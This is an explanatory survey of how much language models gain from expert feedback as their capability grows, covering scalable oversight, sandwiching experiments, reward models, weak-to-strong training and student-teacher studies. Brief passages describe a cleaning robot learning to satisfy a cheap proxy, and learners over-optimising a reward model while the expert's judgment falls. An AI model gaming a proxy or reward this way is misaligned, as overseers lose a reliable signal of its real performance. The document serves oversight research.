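# How the Benefit of Expert Feedback Changes with Model Capability

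## Expert feedback, model capability and the measure of benefit

In machine learning, expert feedback is any signal about a model's work that comes from a person or another model that knows more about the task. The signal may be a label, a score, a demonstration, a hint, a critique or a correction. The model that receives it is the learner. Whoever judges the learner's work is the overseer, who may know more or less than the learner.

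The benefit of expert feedback changes with the model's capability. A weak model makes many mistakes for an expert to correct, but it may be unable to act on the corrections. A strong model can act on most corrections, but it makes fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones can be hard to notice. Feedback can also do harm when an expert objects to a correct answer and the model abandons it.

Few experiments on this subject use human experts. Most researchers have a strong language model write the feedback, which is cheaper and lets them repeat a test thousands of times. Their results apply to human experts only to the extent that the model's comments and mistakes resemble a human expert's.

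### Scalable oversight and the expert's hour

The question matters most to scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI systems whose output is too difficult or too plentiful for people to judge directly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) illustrates the shortage of human judgment with a cleaning robot whose true reward is a person's detailed evaluation. The robot could learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" approximates that evaluation well, and later that checking for visible dirt takes even less effort. The paper suggests using a limited oversight budget to evaluate the true objective a few times and relying on an easier but imperfect proxy the rest of the time.

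Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, emphasize difficulty. They define scalable oversight as the ability to give a model reliable labels, reward signals or critiques even after models have reached broadly human-level performance. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), one fundamental limit is that people can judge hard examples badly even with perfect information and extended time. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) treats cost and difficulty as the two practical sources of the problem. They often occur together, as in the case Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* describes, where models write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to parse.

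When experts can judge the work only slowly, the useful measure is how much a model improves per hour of their time. Ye and Benton (2026) study this case in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They trained models directly on an expert's scores for tasks such as writing a short story, and strong performance took on the order of 100,000 scored outputs. If a person spent ten minutes on each, scoring would take about 16,700 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. Ye and Benton could run the test only because they used a language model as the expert.

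One response to the expense of expert feedback is to have a cheaper AI system do the judging, a practice that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes as quickly becoming more common. An AI judge can cover far more outputs than a person can, but it is less accurate and usually weaker than the system it oversees. The expert's remaining hours may therefore do the most good when spent improving the judge.

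### Forms of feedback

Forms of feedback differ in how much information they carry. A score rates an answer without explaining the rating. A preference ranks one answer above another. A label gives the right answer, while a demonstration shows a complete example of good work. A critique identifies a fault, a correction also fixes it, and a hint gives part of a solution.

An expert must be able to do a task to write a demonstration of it, but can often find a fault in work they could not have produced. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) build on this difference in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*. They use a weak model as a critic and do not ask it to solve the task or select the correct answer.

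A specialist may know even less than a critic and still contribute. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), a specialist confirms or rules out one proposed answer. A rejection, or "complementary label", does not identify the right answer. For example, a narrowly specialised doctor may be sure that a diagnosis is wrong without knowing the right one. Enough rejections still make it possible to evaluate or train a model, and the proof of concept applies this method to benchmarks in finance and medicine.

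### Prompt, weights and reward model

Feedback can act in the learner's prompt, in its weights, or in a separate reward model. In the prompt, feedback is text that the learner reads before it tries again. This requires no training, and the effect ends with the conversation. Training on feedback changes the weights, the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour, so the effect lasts and can spread to tasks the expert never saw.

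Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to change the weights. It trains the learner on inputs paired with desired outputs, making those outputs more probable. The outputs can be an expert's demonstrations or the learner's own answers, corrected by an expert.

In reinforcement learning, the learner produces its own attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training adjusts the learner's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The expert has to judge the attempts but doesn't have to do the task. Training depends on differences between the attempts' scores. If the learner's pass rate on a problem (the share of its attempts that succeed) is zero, marking attempts only as right or wrong gives them all the same score, which doesn't show how to adjust the weights.

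Distillation trains a learner to imitate a teacher model. The learner may copy the teacher's answers or match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each next word, which carry more information. In on-policy distillation, the learner writes the text and the teacher supervises it, so the training addresses the learner's own mistakes.

Any of these methods may teach a model something new, or may only bring out an ability it already has, which is called elicitation. The distinction matters for the value of an expert because a few examples can be enough to bring out an existing ability, while teaching a new one may take far more.

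A reward model scores outputs in place of the expert during training. It is based on the expert's judgments and can score as many outputs as training requires. Relying on it can lead to over-optimisation, in which the learner's score from the reward model keeps rising while the expert's opinion of the work falls. To address this, Ye and Benton train the learner against the reward model, stop when the expert's scores begin to drop, collect new written feedback on the learner's current outputs, and update the reward model before resuming training.

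Their experiments also compared numerical scores with written feedback. When they trained the reward model only to predict the expert's scores, over-optimisation began within 200 training steps after every update. A reward model trained on the same amount of data, but with the expert's full written assessments, remained reliable enough for the learner to match the performance of direct expert training. In a lighter version, written comments alone worked as well as comments with the score.

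### Capability relative to the task and to the expert

"Capability" has two meanings in this subject. It can mean how often a model succeeds at a task unaided, or how much better or worse the model is than the expert overseeing it. A model that solves one research problem in ten is weak relative to the task but may still be a better mathematician than the person checking its proofs. Conversely, a model that corrects 99% of spelling mistakes is strong relative to the task but may still be worse than a good proofreader.

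The better a model already is at a task, the less room it has to improve. Its capability relative to the expert also affects whether the expert notices its errors and has anything to add. However, a learner can gain less from a much stronger teacher than from a moderately stronger one, a finding researchers call the capacity gap.

When a model improves while the expert and the tasks stay the same, both quantities change at once, so comparing a small model with a large one cannot show which quantity caused a difference in benefit. An experimenter can separate their effects by pairing one model with several experts, or by giving the same model and expert easier and harder tasks.

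Sandwiching is an experimental design for cases where the overseer is weaker than the learner. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues worked it out in detail. The experimenters choose a task on which the model is better than the people supervising it but worse than experts. Cotra's example is medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, along with a great deal of outdated and false material. People without medical training must get reliable advice from it without help from clinicians or the medical literature. They try methods until they are satisfied with the result. Clinicians then compare the model with one they have supervised themselves.

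The design is informative because the experts take no part until the end. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a model stronger than any human, but here the experts can still find the non-experts' mistakes. Bowman and colleagues ran a first experiment in this style with human participants and a chat assistant. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) keeps the same roles and measures success by the gap between what non-experts and experts achieve as supervisors.

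Ye and Benton also call their experiments sandwiching, but their expert is much stronger than the learner and gives feedback throughout training, while the weak party is the reward model. Their results concern how to get the most from a small amount of good supervision, not whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do.

### Raw gain, normalised gain and the retry

Raw gain is accuracy with feedback minus accuracy without it. Normalised gain divides this difference by the room left for improvement:

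normalised gain = (accuracy with feedback − accuracy without feedback) / (1 − accuracy without feedback)

Suppose feedback raises one model's accuracy from 40% to 70% and another's from 90% to 95%. The raw gains are 30 points and 5 points, but the normalised gain is 0.5 for both, since feedback halves each model's errors. Raw gain is suited to deciding where to send a scarce expert, because it counts the additional right answers. Normalised gain better measures how well a model uses the feedback it gets.

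Normalised gain is unreliable when a model's initial score is close to the maximum. If a few questions in a test have faulty answer keys, no feedback can help with them, and they make up a large share of the points a strong model has left to gain. Dividing by this small remainder also magnifies every measurement error.

The accuracy "without feedback" must come from a second attempt, because a model often improves just by trying again. It generates a new answer, uses more computation and may fix a formatting error. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, as part of a larger experiment on student and teacher models. Over up to ten attempts, students gained on average 20.7 points on olympiad mathematics without a teacher and 36.9 with the best available teacher for each student. The corresponding gains were 17.8 and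 35.1 points on competitive programming, 11.6 and 23.1 on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and 7.6 and 17.6 on a set of linguistic puzzles. Retrying alone therefore produced roughly half of the apparent benefit of feedback.

Cupiał and colleagues define raw and normalised gain relative to the first attempt, so their gains include the effect of retrying unless one subtracts it. Their protocol also makes feedback look more beneficial because an automatic checker ends the exchange as soon as the student is right, so the teacher cannot talk the student out of a correct answer.

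### Performance gap recovered and expert samples

For training, the usual measure is performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between a baseline and the best attainable performance that a method covers:

PGR = (performance of the method − baseline) / (best attainable performance − baseline)

Burns and colleagues introduced performance gap recovered (PGR) in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) to measure how well strong models learn from weak ones. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the procedure, which requires three trained models. A small model learns from true labels and supplies the baseline. A large model learns from the small model's labels, which is the method under test. Another copy of the large model learns from the true labels and supplies the ceiling. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its weak teacher, and a PGR of 1 means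 it does as well as it would have with true labels. For example, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, report a PGR of 0.23 on a test of chat preferences for the best of four established methods that they tuned by hand.

Ye and Benton borrow PGR but change its end points. Their baseline is the learner before training, and their ceiling is the learner after direct training on the expert's scores. Their PGR values are therefore not comparable with those of Burns and colleagues. Normalised gain is the same formula with unaided accuracy as the baseline and a perfect score as the ceiling.

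PGR doesn't account for how much expert feedback is used, so Ye and Benton also count expert samples, the outputs that the expert has to assess. One of their two learners, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. The other, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote plans for experiments in alignment research with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. Direct training raised the score the expert gave by 39 points for the stories and 18 points for the plans. These increases define the gaps in the table. Savings are compared with the number of samples used in direct training.

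| Method | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Expert feedback rewrites the learner's prompt | No gain | 25% of the gap |
| Training against a reward model without expert guidance | 8% | 39% |
| Training against a reward model with expert guidance in its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer samples |
| Training against a reward model fine-tuned on expert feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer samples, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer samples |

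Feedback helped most when it changed the reward model's weights. Written guidance in the reward model's prompt took Qwen3-8B from 8% of the gap to 35%, but Haiku 4.5 did no better with it. Ye and Benton suggest that more intelligent models may benefit less from explicit guidance on how to grade, since the stronger model already graded fairly well. This is plausible, but the two settings also had different tasks and experts, and each method had only one or two training runs.

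### User feedback to a weaker and a stronger model

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compares a weaker model, Qwen3-8B, and a stronger one, Gemini-3-Flash, against the right baseline, a revision without feedback.

The main test used 500 demanding user queries, chiefly in programming, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini-3-Flash then wrote four faulty versions of each answer, 2,000 in total. It reversed a cause and its effect in one, deleted a crucial detail in another, swapped one name or quantity for another in the third, and inverted a logical condition in the fourth. In one example, a database command that removes inactive accounts was changed to remove all accounts. Gemini-3-Flash also wrote the feedback, imitating a hurried user who says how to fix the mistake. Each tested model revised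 every faulty answer twice, once with the feedback and once with only an instruction to improve the answer.

The second test used 1,000 cases from real conversations. One language model picked out the messages in which users objected to an answer or asked again, and another kept only the objections that would apply to anyone with the same question. The users were not necessarily experts.

In both tests, a stronger model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, judged whether a revision had resolved the issue. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates. Qwen3-8B has two rows for planted errors because the paper's text and tables give different figures.

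| Test and model | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback | Raw gain (points) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B (running text) | 42.7% | 77.9% | 35.2 | 0.61 |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B (tables) | 49.2% | 80.8% | 31.6 | 0.62 |
| Planted errors, Gemini-3-Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 9.3 | 0.68 |
| Real conversations, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 27 | 0.36 |
| Real conversations, Gemini-3-Flash | 70% | 89% | 19 | 0.63 |

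The weaker model gains more points, but the stronger one removes a larger share of its remaining failures. The difference in that share is large on real conversations and slight on planted errors, where a gap between 0.62 and 0.68 is not far outside what sampling error could produce with only 500 underlying queries.

The disagreement over Qwen3-8B hardly affects the normalised gain, but the raw gain remains uncertain. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also count 574 cases in which Qwen3-8B succeeded with feedback and failed without it. That is 28.7% of 2,000, too few for a gain of even 31.6 points unless some cases were left out of the count.

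The gap was larger on real conversations, but it was measured less reliably there. Human annotators checked a sample of the judge's decisions, and agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.81 for planted errors and 0.24 for real conversations. The judge was given the correct repair for planted errors, but for real ones it had only the user's words, which might be no more than "that is incorrect". Don-Yehiya and colleagues call the measure an approximation for real conversations. The measure also favours the revision made with feedback in these conversations, because the model saw the user's complaint only when making that revision, and a model can satisfy a complaint without making the answer correct.

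Initial results for another model, GPT-OSS-20B, suggest that making more errors does not always mean benefiting more from feedback. Without feedback, it resolved 48.5% of about 400 planted errors, almost the same share as Qwen3-8B in the tables. With feedback, it resolved only 54.7%, a normalised gain of 0.12. The two models had almost the same room for improvement, but their normalised gains differed fivefold.

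Less informative feedback helped less. When it named the problem without the solution, Qwen3-8B resolved 65.9% of the errors and Gemini-3-Flash 92.8%. When it stated only that the answer was wrong, they resolved 59.5% and 89.7%. On these figures, Gemini-3-Flash still has the higher normalised gain at both levels. However, an appendix gives it a lower baseline of 81.7% and a rate of 84.9% after the bare statement that the answer was wrong. Its normalised gain would then be 0.17, below Qwen3-8B's 0.20. For reversed causes, the bare statement lowered Gemini-3-Flash's success from 84.8% to 79.6%, though with about 100 queries of each type that could be chance.

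The measured benefit also depends on what the judge is shown. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini-3.1-Pro compare the two revisions directly, this time without showing it the feedback that states the repair. When Gemini-3-Flash revised answers with planted errors, the judge preferred the revision made without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the one made with feedback in 27.2%, and rated the rest as ties. In the 205 cases where only the revision with feedback made the repair, the judge chose the repaired answer 54.6% of the time. In the matching cases from real conversations, it did so 34% of the time.

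Their explanation is that a judge tends to miss the faults that a model of similar strength cannot repair alone. To test this, they had Gemini-3-Flash choose between Qwen3-8B's revisions with and without feedback, in cases where only the revision with feedback was correct. Gemini-3-Flash chose the correct revision in 87.7% of the cases where it could repair the fault without help, and in 72.2% of those where it could do so only with feedback. Evaluating feedback by a judge's preferences can therefore make it look useless or harmful in the cases where the expert knew something the judge did not.

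The design limits what the study can show about experts. The faults were in o3's answers, so neither model was correcting its own mistakes. The stronger reviser had also planted the errors and written the complaints, which may have made them easier for it to handle. In the main test, the feedback was always correct and contained the repair, whereas an expert who has to find the errors first will sometimes miss them or object to a correct answer.

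### An accounting identity

A short formula brings these possibilities together. It is this text's own bookkeeping and has no published source behind it:

change in accuracy = e·d·u − (1 − e)·f·w

Here e is the learner's error rate without feedback, the detection rate d is the share of those errors that the overseer notices, and the uptake rate u is the share of correctly flagged errors that the learner then repairs. The product e·d·u is the share of all answers that go from wrong to right. The overseer also makes false corrections, objecting to a share f of the right answers, and the learner gives way in a share w of those cases. The second product, (1 − e)·f·w, is the share of all answers that go from right to wrong.

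The formula is exact only when there is one round of feedback, every answer is either right or wrong, and an answer that draws no objection stays unchanged. If the learner would revise its work even without feedback, e must be the error rate after an unaided retry, and the formula becomes an approximation because the overseer comments on the first attempt. The formula treats all errors equally, so it is no guide when one mistake is far more serious than another. It also leaves out training, where feedback on one answer can change thousands of others.

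In the main test by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, every answer was faulty and the learner received a correct objection to each one. Every error was detected and false corrections were impossible, so the normalised gain of about 0.6 to 0.7 is approximately the uptake rate.

Dividing the formula by e gives the normalised gain in general:

normalised gain = d·u − ((1 − e)/e)·f·w

Without false corrections, normalised gain is detection multiplied by uptake, and it need not fall as the learner improves. False corrections subtract a second term, which grows as errors become rare because there are then more right answers that feedback could spoil for each wrong answer it could fix. Feedback does net harm once e/(1 − e) falls below f·w/(d·u).

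None of the four rates is a fixed property of the expert. Detection depends on how the overseer compares with the learner, and it may fall as the learner's errors become subtler. Uptake depends largely on the learner, as the contrast between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B suggests. A more capable learner may defend right answers better, or it may defer more readily to whoever corrects it. The formula does not determine how the rates change as models improve, so this has to be measured by experiment.

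## How well a model can use the feedback it is given

The uptake rate measures how well a learner uses feedback, which is a different ability from solving problems unaided. A learner can agree with a correct and specific criticism and still repeat its wrong answer, while another with a lower unaided score may fix the error immediately.

Early experiments suggested that a model's ability to use feedback depends on its size. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), Scheurer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of several sizes, including versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, on a task that requires almost no knowledge. The models had to remove the words named in the feedback, up to three, from program-generated sentences containing up to ten offensive words. Only the largest, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded in more than a negligible share of cases. A follow-up,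 *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), reports the same result.

That threshold is now much lower. In the 2026 experiments by Cupiał and colleagues, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters solved 11.1% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems in ten unaided attempts, and 28.3% with the best available teacher. The number of parameters a model needs to use feedback therefore depends on its training and on the task.

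### Thirteen students and thirteen teachers

Cupiał and colleagues tested thirteen open-weight models from four families (Gemma 4, Llama 3, Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS), ranging from 1 to 120 billion parameters. Every model served as a student to every model, including itself, which made 169 student-teacher pairs for each set of tasks. The tasks were 512 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH, 512 programming problems from Codeforces, 300 linguistic puzzles from Linguini, and 400 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1.

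A student had up to ten attempts at each problem. After a wrong attempt, the teacher had to identify the most important mistake without revealing the final answer. Both could see only the latest round of the exchange. The teachers did not have the answers, but on Codeforces they saw the results of running the student's program on test cases, and on ARC-AGI-1 they saw a short report of how the student's grid differed from the correct one.

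In one control, the student received only an instruction to revise its previous solution. In the other, the student acted as its own teacher. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over students.

| Task set | First attempt | Ten attempts, retrying alone | Ten attempts, own criticism | Ten attempts, average teacher | Ten attempts, best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 23.8 | 43.9 | 48.6 | 52.1 | 60.5 |
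| Codeforces | 33.2 | 52.8 | 57.0 | 60.4 | 68.7 |
| Linguini | 3.7 | 12.0 | 12.6 | 14.4 | 21.6 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 10.1 | 18.2 | 26.9 | 27.8 | 33.2 |

Cupiał and colleagues report that the best teacher raises a student's score by 9.2 to 16.6 points over retrying alone, although their table gives the lower figure as 9.6. The average teacher adds only 2.4 to 9.6 points. The best-teacher figures are also somewhat too high, because the researchers picked each student's best teacher after seeing the results. With 300 to 512 problems per set, the highest of thirteen scores will be partly due to luck.

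Gemma 4 31B solved about 53% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles on its first attempt in the main experiment but only 10.5% in the retry control, although the two conditions should be the same up to that point. Leaving this student out reduces the best teacher's advantage on ARC-AGI-1 from 15 points to about 12, and the advantage of self-criticism from 8.7 points to roughly 5.

Self-criticism helped some students a great deal and harmed others. On Omni-MATH, Qwen3.5-9B scored 34.4% with retrying alone and 62.9% with self-criticism, close to the 68.0% it reached with its best teacher. Self-criticism adds no outside knowledge, so the instruction to look for the mistake was enough to produce most of the improvement. The same treatment lowered the scores of GPT-OSS-120B from 67.8% to 61.5% and Llama 3.1 8B from 24.6% to 20.7%.

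Most of the improvement comes early. The second attempt, the first made after feedback, accounts for 30.5% to 58.1% of the total gain, and the first five attempts account for 70.8% to 86.8%. An expert with limited time would usually do better to comment once or twice on many problems than ten times on a few.

### Weak and strong students

The pattern differs between the task sets, which the averages don't show. For six of the students, the next table shows how many percentage points higher the score was with the best teacher than with retrying alone. These values are differences between the published scores.

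| Student | Omni-MATH | Codeforces | Linguini | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 17.2 | 19.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.2 | 31.4 | 14.3 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 19.3 | 22.1 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.6 | 12.4 | 11.0 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 10.8 | 14.8 | 11.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0 | 12.1 | 11.7 | 8.7 |

On Linguini and ARC-AGI-1, the hardest sets for these models, the weakest students could make almost no use of a teacher's help. On the other two sets, the weaker students gained more than the strongest ones, and students in the lower and middle part of the range gained the most. The strongest students had less room to improve, but that does not fully explain their smaller gains. Of the Omni-MATH problems each student still had not solved after retrying, the best teacher helped Llama 3.2 1B solve 19%, Qwen3.5-9B 51%, and GPT-OSS-120B only 6%.

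That last figure does not show whether GPT-OSS-120B is bad at using feedback or its teachers were too weak to help. Few of the available teachers could solve the problems that it had failed ten times, and none had access to the answers.

Of two strong students, the one that started with higher scores on Codeforces and Linguini finished with lower ones. Averaged over teachers, GPT-OSS-120B solved 68.3% of the Codeforces problems on its first attempt and 81.2% after ten, while Gemma 4 31B went from 57.5% to 91.1%. On Linguini, GPT-OSS-120B rose from 13.7% to 25.4% and Gemma 4 31B from 9.5% to 36.8%. Cupiał and colleagues treat this as evidence that solving problems and using feedback are different capabilities. However, much of the difference comes from retrying. Without a teacher, Gemma 4 31B reached 84.2% on Codeforces and 32.1% on Linguini. GPT-OSS-120B reached 27.7% on Linguini without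 a teacher, slightly more than its average with one.

### How much depends on the student

Cupiał and colleagues' main conclusion is that the student matters far more than the teacher. Across the 169 pairs, the student's identity alone accounted for 77.1% to 96.5% of the variation in gain, depending on the task set, and the teacher's alone for 1.3% to 12.4%. (An appendix gives 79.9% to 96.3% and 1.2% to 13.2%.) They infer that the ability to act on feedback is a central bottleneck.

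The percentages overstate how much uptake matters, because the gains include what the student would have achieved by retrying alone. That part of the gain is the same whoever teaches, but it varies widely between students. On Omni-MATH, retrying alone raised Llama 3.2 1B's score by 7.4 points and Qwen3.5-27B's by 49.6 points. A student that improves a lot by itself therefore appears to learn well from every teacher. Subtracting each student's retry gain before dividing up the variation would give a fairer estimate and would probably reduce the student's share.

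Some of these retry gains may come from fixing unfinished or badly formatted first answers rather than from reasoning. Qwen3.5-27B solved about 12% of the Omni-MATH problems on its first attempt and 61.7% within ten, a jump that suggests this happened. Cupiał and colleagues themselves warn that a very large improvement on the second attempt can be an artefact of this kind.

The choice of teacher also matters more for a given student than the percentages suggest. Between a student's best and worst teachers, the average difference in final accuracy was 15.8 points on Omni-MATH, 16.3 on Codeforces, 11.7 on Linguini and 9.0 on ARC-AGI-1. On Linguini, this difference was larger than the average total gain of 10.7 points. Choosing the student carefully is important, but someone who already has a model can still benefit from choosing its teacher well.

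Choosing a teacher by its test score is unreliable. For a fixed student, the rank correlation between a teacher's own first-attempt accuracy and the student's results ranged from 0.21 on Omni-MATH to just over 0.5 on Codeforces, where 1 would mean better solvers were always better teachers. When two teachers differed in accuracy, the weaker solver produced the better result in 28.9% to 41.4% of comparisons. On Omni-MATH, Gemma 4 26B solved about 24% of the problems on its first attempt, against 55.5% for GPT-OSS-120B, yet it was the best teacher for ten of the thirteen students, including GPT-OSS-120B.

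A teacher has to find the student's particular error and describe it in a way the student can act on, and a model that solves problems well may do this badly. First-attempt accuracy is also a poor measure of these models' ability. Gemma 4 26B reached 67.2% on the same problems after ten attempts with its own criticism, so its first score greatly understated its mathematical ability. Some of the models that seem to teach well despite being weak solvers are probably better solvers than their first-attempt scores indicate.

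### Longer histories and teachers who know the answer

In a smaller experiment with only the four Gemma 4 models, Cupiał and colleagues varied how many past rounds the teacher and student could see. They measured accuracy averaged over all ten attempts, which rewards early success. Showing the last five rounds instead of one raised this average by 9.4 points on Omni-MATH and 12.3 on Codeforces. On Linguini, showing three rounds raised it from 21.0% to 24.8%. The benefit on Codeforces was about 21 points when the teacher was a better solver than the student, and about 5 points otherwise. A capable teacher may be able to spot a repeated mistake in a longer history, but the teacher and student both saw that history, so the experiment cannot show which of them used it.

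Giving the teacher the answer helped far more on Linguini than on the other tasks. On Linguini, average accuracy rose from 15.1% to 33.1%, and accuracy after ten attempts rose from 19.5% to 46.3%. On Omni-MATH, the average rose from 42.8% to 47.5%, and giving the teacher the whole worked solution did no better. On ARC-AGI-1, final accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.8%. On Codeforces, giving the teacher a reference solution raised the average only from 54.7% to 55.6%, presumably because the teacher could already see what was wrong from the test results.

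The Linguini result qualifies the claim that the student is the bottleneck. In the main experiment, teachers who could not work out the rule behind a puzzle had little to pass on, so the choice of teacher made little difference. Once the teachers had the answer, the same students solved more than twice as many puzzles, so they were already able to use better feedback than they had received in the main experiment.

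Part of the increase may come from leakage. Cupiał and colleagues had another model check the teachers' messages to one student on Omni-MATH and Linguini. The checker found giveaways in no more than 5% of the messages, and found them more often when the teacher had the answer. But a student that keeps failing receives up to nine messages, and with nine messages at 5% each, it would have more than a one-in-three chance of receiving at least one giveaway.

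A human expert who knows the answer is more like the informed teacher than the uninformed one, so on tasks like the linguistic puzzles, an expert could help much more than the main experiment suggests. It is less clear whether the expert would teach as these models do. *SEFORA* (2026), a study of feedback on student essays, compared language models' comments with instructors' comments. Of the comments from the strongest GPT model tested, 38% matched a point the instructor had raised, and the model found 27% of the instructors' points. This low overlap makes a model a doubtful substitute for a particular human expert, though it does not prove that the model's advice was worse, since two instructors might also disagree about an essay.

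### Models that resist good feedback

If the uninformed teachers were the only obstacle, a teacher with full information should bring students close to a perfect score. *FEEDBACK FRICTION* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a teacher, GPT-4.1 mini, that had the correct answer, the student's entire history of attempts and, for some tasks, the complete solution. A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. The students were three Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of which reasons at length before answering. Each had up to ten rounds of feedback on problems from nine task sets, including competition mathematics, graduate-level science and general knowledge.

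Jiang and colleagues compared the results with a target accuracy, the score an ideal student would reach by using all the feedback it received. The target was below 100% where the feedback was faulty. All the students improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below the target. Even the best models remained 15% to 25% below it on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and 3% to 8% below it on the GPQA science questions. The version of Claude that reasons at length started at about 50% on AIME, compared with 20% to 35% for the others, but it also levelled off well below the target.

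They then had another model, o4-mini, classify the problems that the two Claude models never solved. It attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them to what the paper calls feedback resistance, where the feedback was clear and correct but the student failed to incorporate it. It attributed at most 30.8% to faulty feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the classifications in a sample. Some of the percentages are based on few problems, since AIME 2024 has only 30 questions and the better models left few unsolved.

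"Resistance" covers two failures. In the first, the student ignores advice that it could have followed. On multiple-choice questions, a student told only that its answer is wrong can eliminate options until it finds the right one, but students often kept returning to one or two choices. In the second, the student accepts the advice but lacks the skill to carry it out. No student scored above 20% on an invented form of multiplication that applies hexadecimal rules to ordinary numbers, even after ten rounds. Making students more responsive to feedback would fix the first failure but do little for the second.

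Jiang and colleagues tested several possible causes of the shortfall, but none fully explained it. A student's confidence in its first answer did not predict whether it would improve, and neither did the number of reasoning steps a problem required or the popularity of the people or places in a question, a proxy for how often they occurred in the training data. Different models kept failing on different questions, so the questions alone are not responsible. Making the output more random in each round had little effect. Generating 25 answers and discarding those that had already failed helped more, which suggests that repetition causes part of the shortfall, but the students still missed the target.

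More detailed feedback did help these students. Compared with telling them only that an answer was wrong, the teacher's explanations raised final accuracy on AIME by 26.7 points for both Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick and by 33.3 points for Llama 4 Scout. On GPQA, the increases were 6.6 points for Llama 3.3, 10.6 for Maverick and 13.1 for Scout. The paper suggests that newer and more powerful models may be more receptive to good feedback. Three models from one developer are too few to establish that, and the difference between 26.7 and 33.3 points on AIME is two questions out of 30.

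### When more informative feedback lowers the score

Extra information does not always help, and its effect can depend on how the student approaches the task. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave four models 50 instances of the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order on a three-by-three board. The models could not run code. The prompts contained either the rules alone, worked examples with step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought), or worked examples that imitate a search algorithm (algorithm-of-thought).

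A model that failed a puzzle received up to three more attempts under each of three conditions, with each attempt starting from the last valid position it had reached. In the control condition, it saw only the board. With specific feedback, it learned what had gone wrong, such as which move was illegal. With suggestive feedback, it also learned the number of moves in the shortest solution. A program generated the feedback, so it was accurate but contained none of the strategy that a human expert might explain.

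Llama 3.1 8B solved no puzzles at first and none with any kind of feedback. With the algorithm-of-thought prompt, GPT-5-Thinking rose from 30% of the puzzles to 68% with suggestive feedback, and it did better with each increase in information. Part of that rise came from the extra attempts and the saved progress. With the chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-5-Thinking started at 22% and did steadily worse as the feedback became more informative. GPT-5-mini declined in the same way under that prompt, and its best result, 18%, came in the control condition, which gave no feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro also peaked at 18%, once in the control condition and once with suggestive feedback.

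With 50 puzzles, a difference of three or four successes could be due to chance. The decline is more credible because it appeared in two models, but both come from OpenAI and the study used only one kind of puzzle. Schepanowski and Ling do not establish a cause. Being told the length of the shortest solution may have led the models to pass over a longer route they could have followed. This is a guess, and it would not explain a decline that began with specific feedback.

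Llama 3.1 8B failed mostly by making illegal moves, because it lost track of the board. Telling it that a move was illegal corrects that mistake but leaves it just as likely to make another a few moves later. Even the stronger models needed more than this kind of correction. When the researchers gave the models a list of legal moves and asked for one move at a time, none solved a single puzzle, and GPT-5-Thinking repeated an earlier position in every game. The models no longer had to work out which moves were legal, but they also couldn't plan a whole sequence in one answer, which may be why this help did more harm than good.

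### Training a model to use feedback

The results so far concern models as their developers released them, but two groups of experiments from 2026 treat uptake as a skill that training can improve. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) first measured uptake in four leading models. Larger Gemini 2.5 models generally did better than smaller ones over several rounds of feedback. GPT-5 did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro even on HardMath2, a set of applied mathematics problems on which the two started nearly level. As in the open-weight experiments, models with similar unaided scores can differ in how much they gain from a teacher.

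The training turns a problem with a checkable answer into a conversation. The student attempts the problem, and if its answer is wrong, a teacher with access to the solution gives a hint without stating the answer. Reinforcement learning then rewards the student if it solves the problem within a fixed number of turns. The teacher can be a copy of the student, because the teacher's contribution is its access to the solution. The method is therefore inexpensive and needs no stronger model or human expert.

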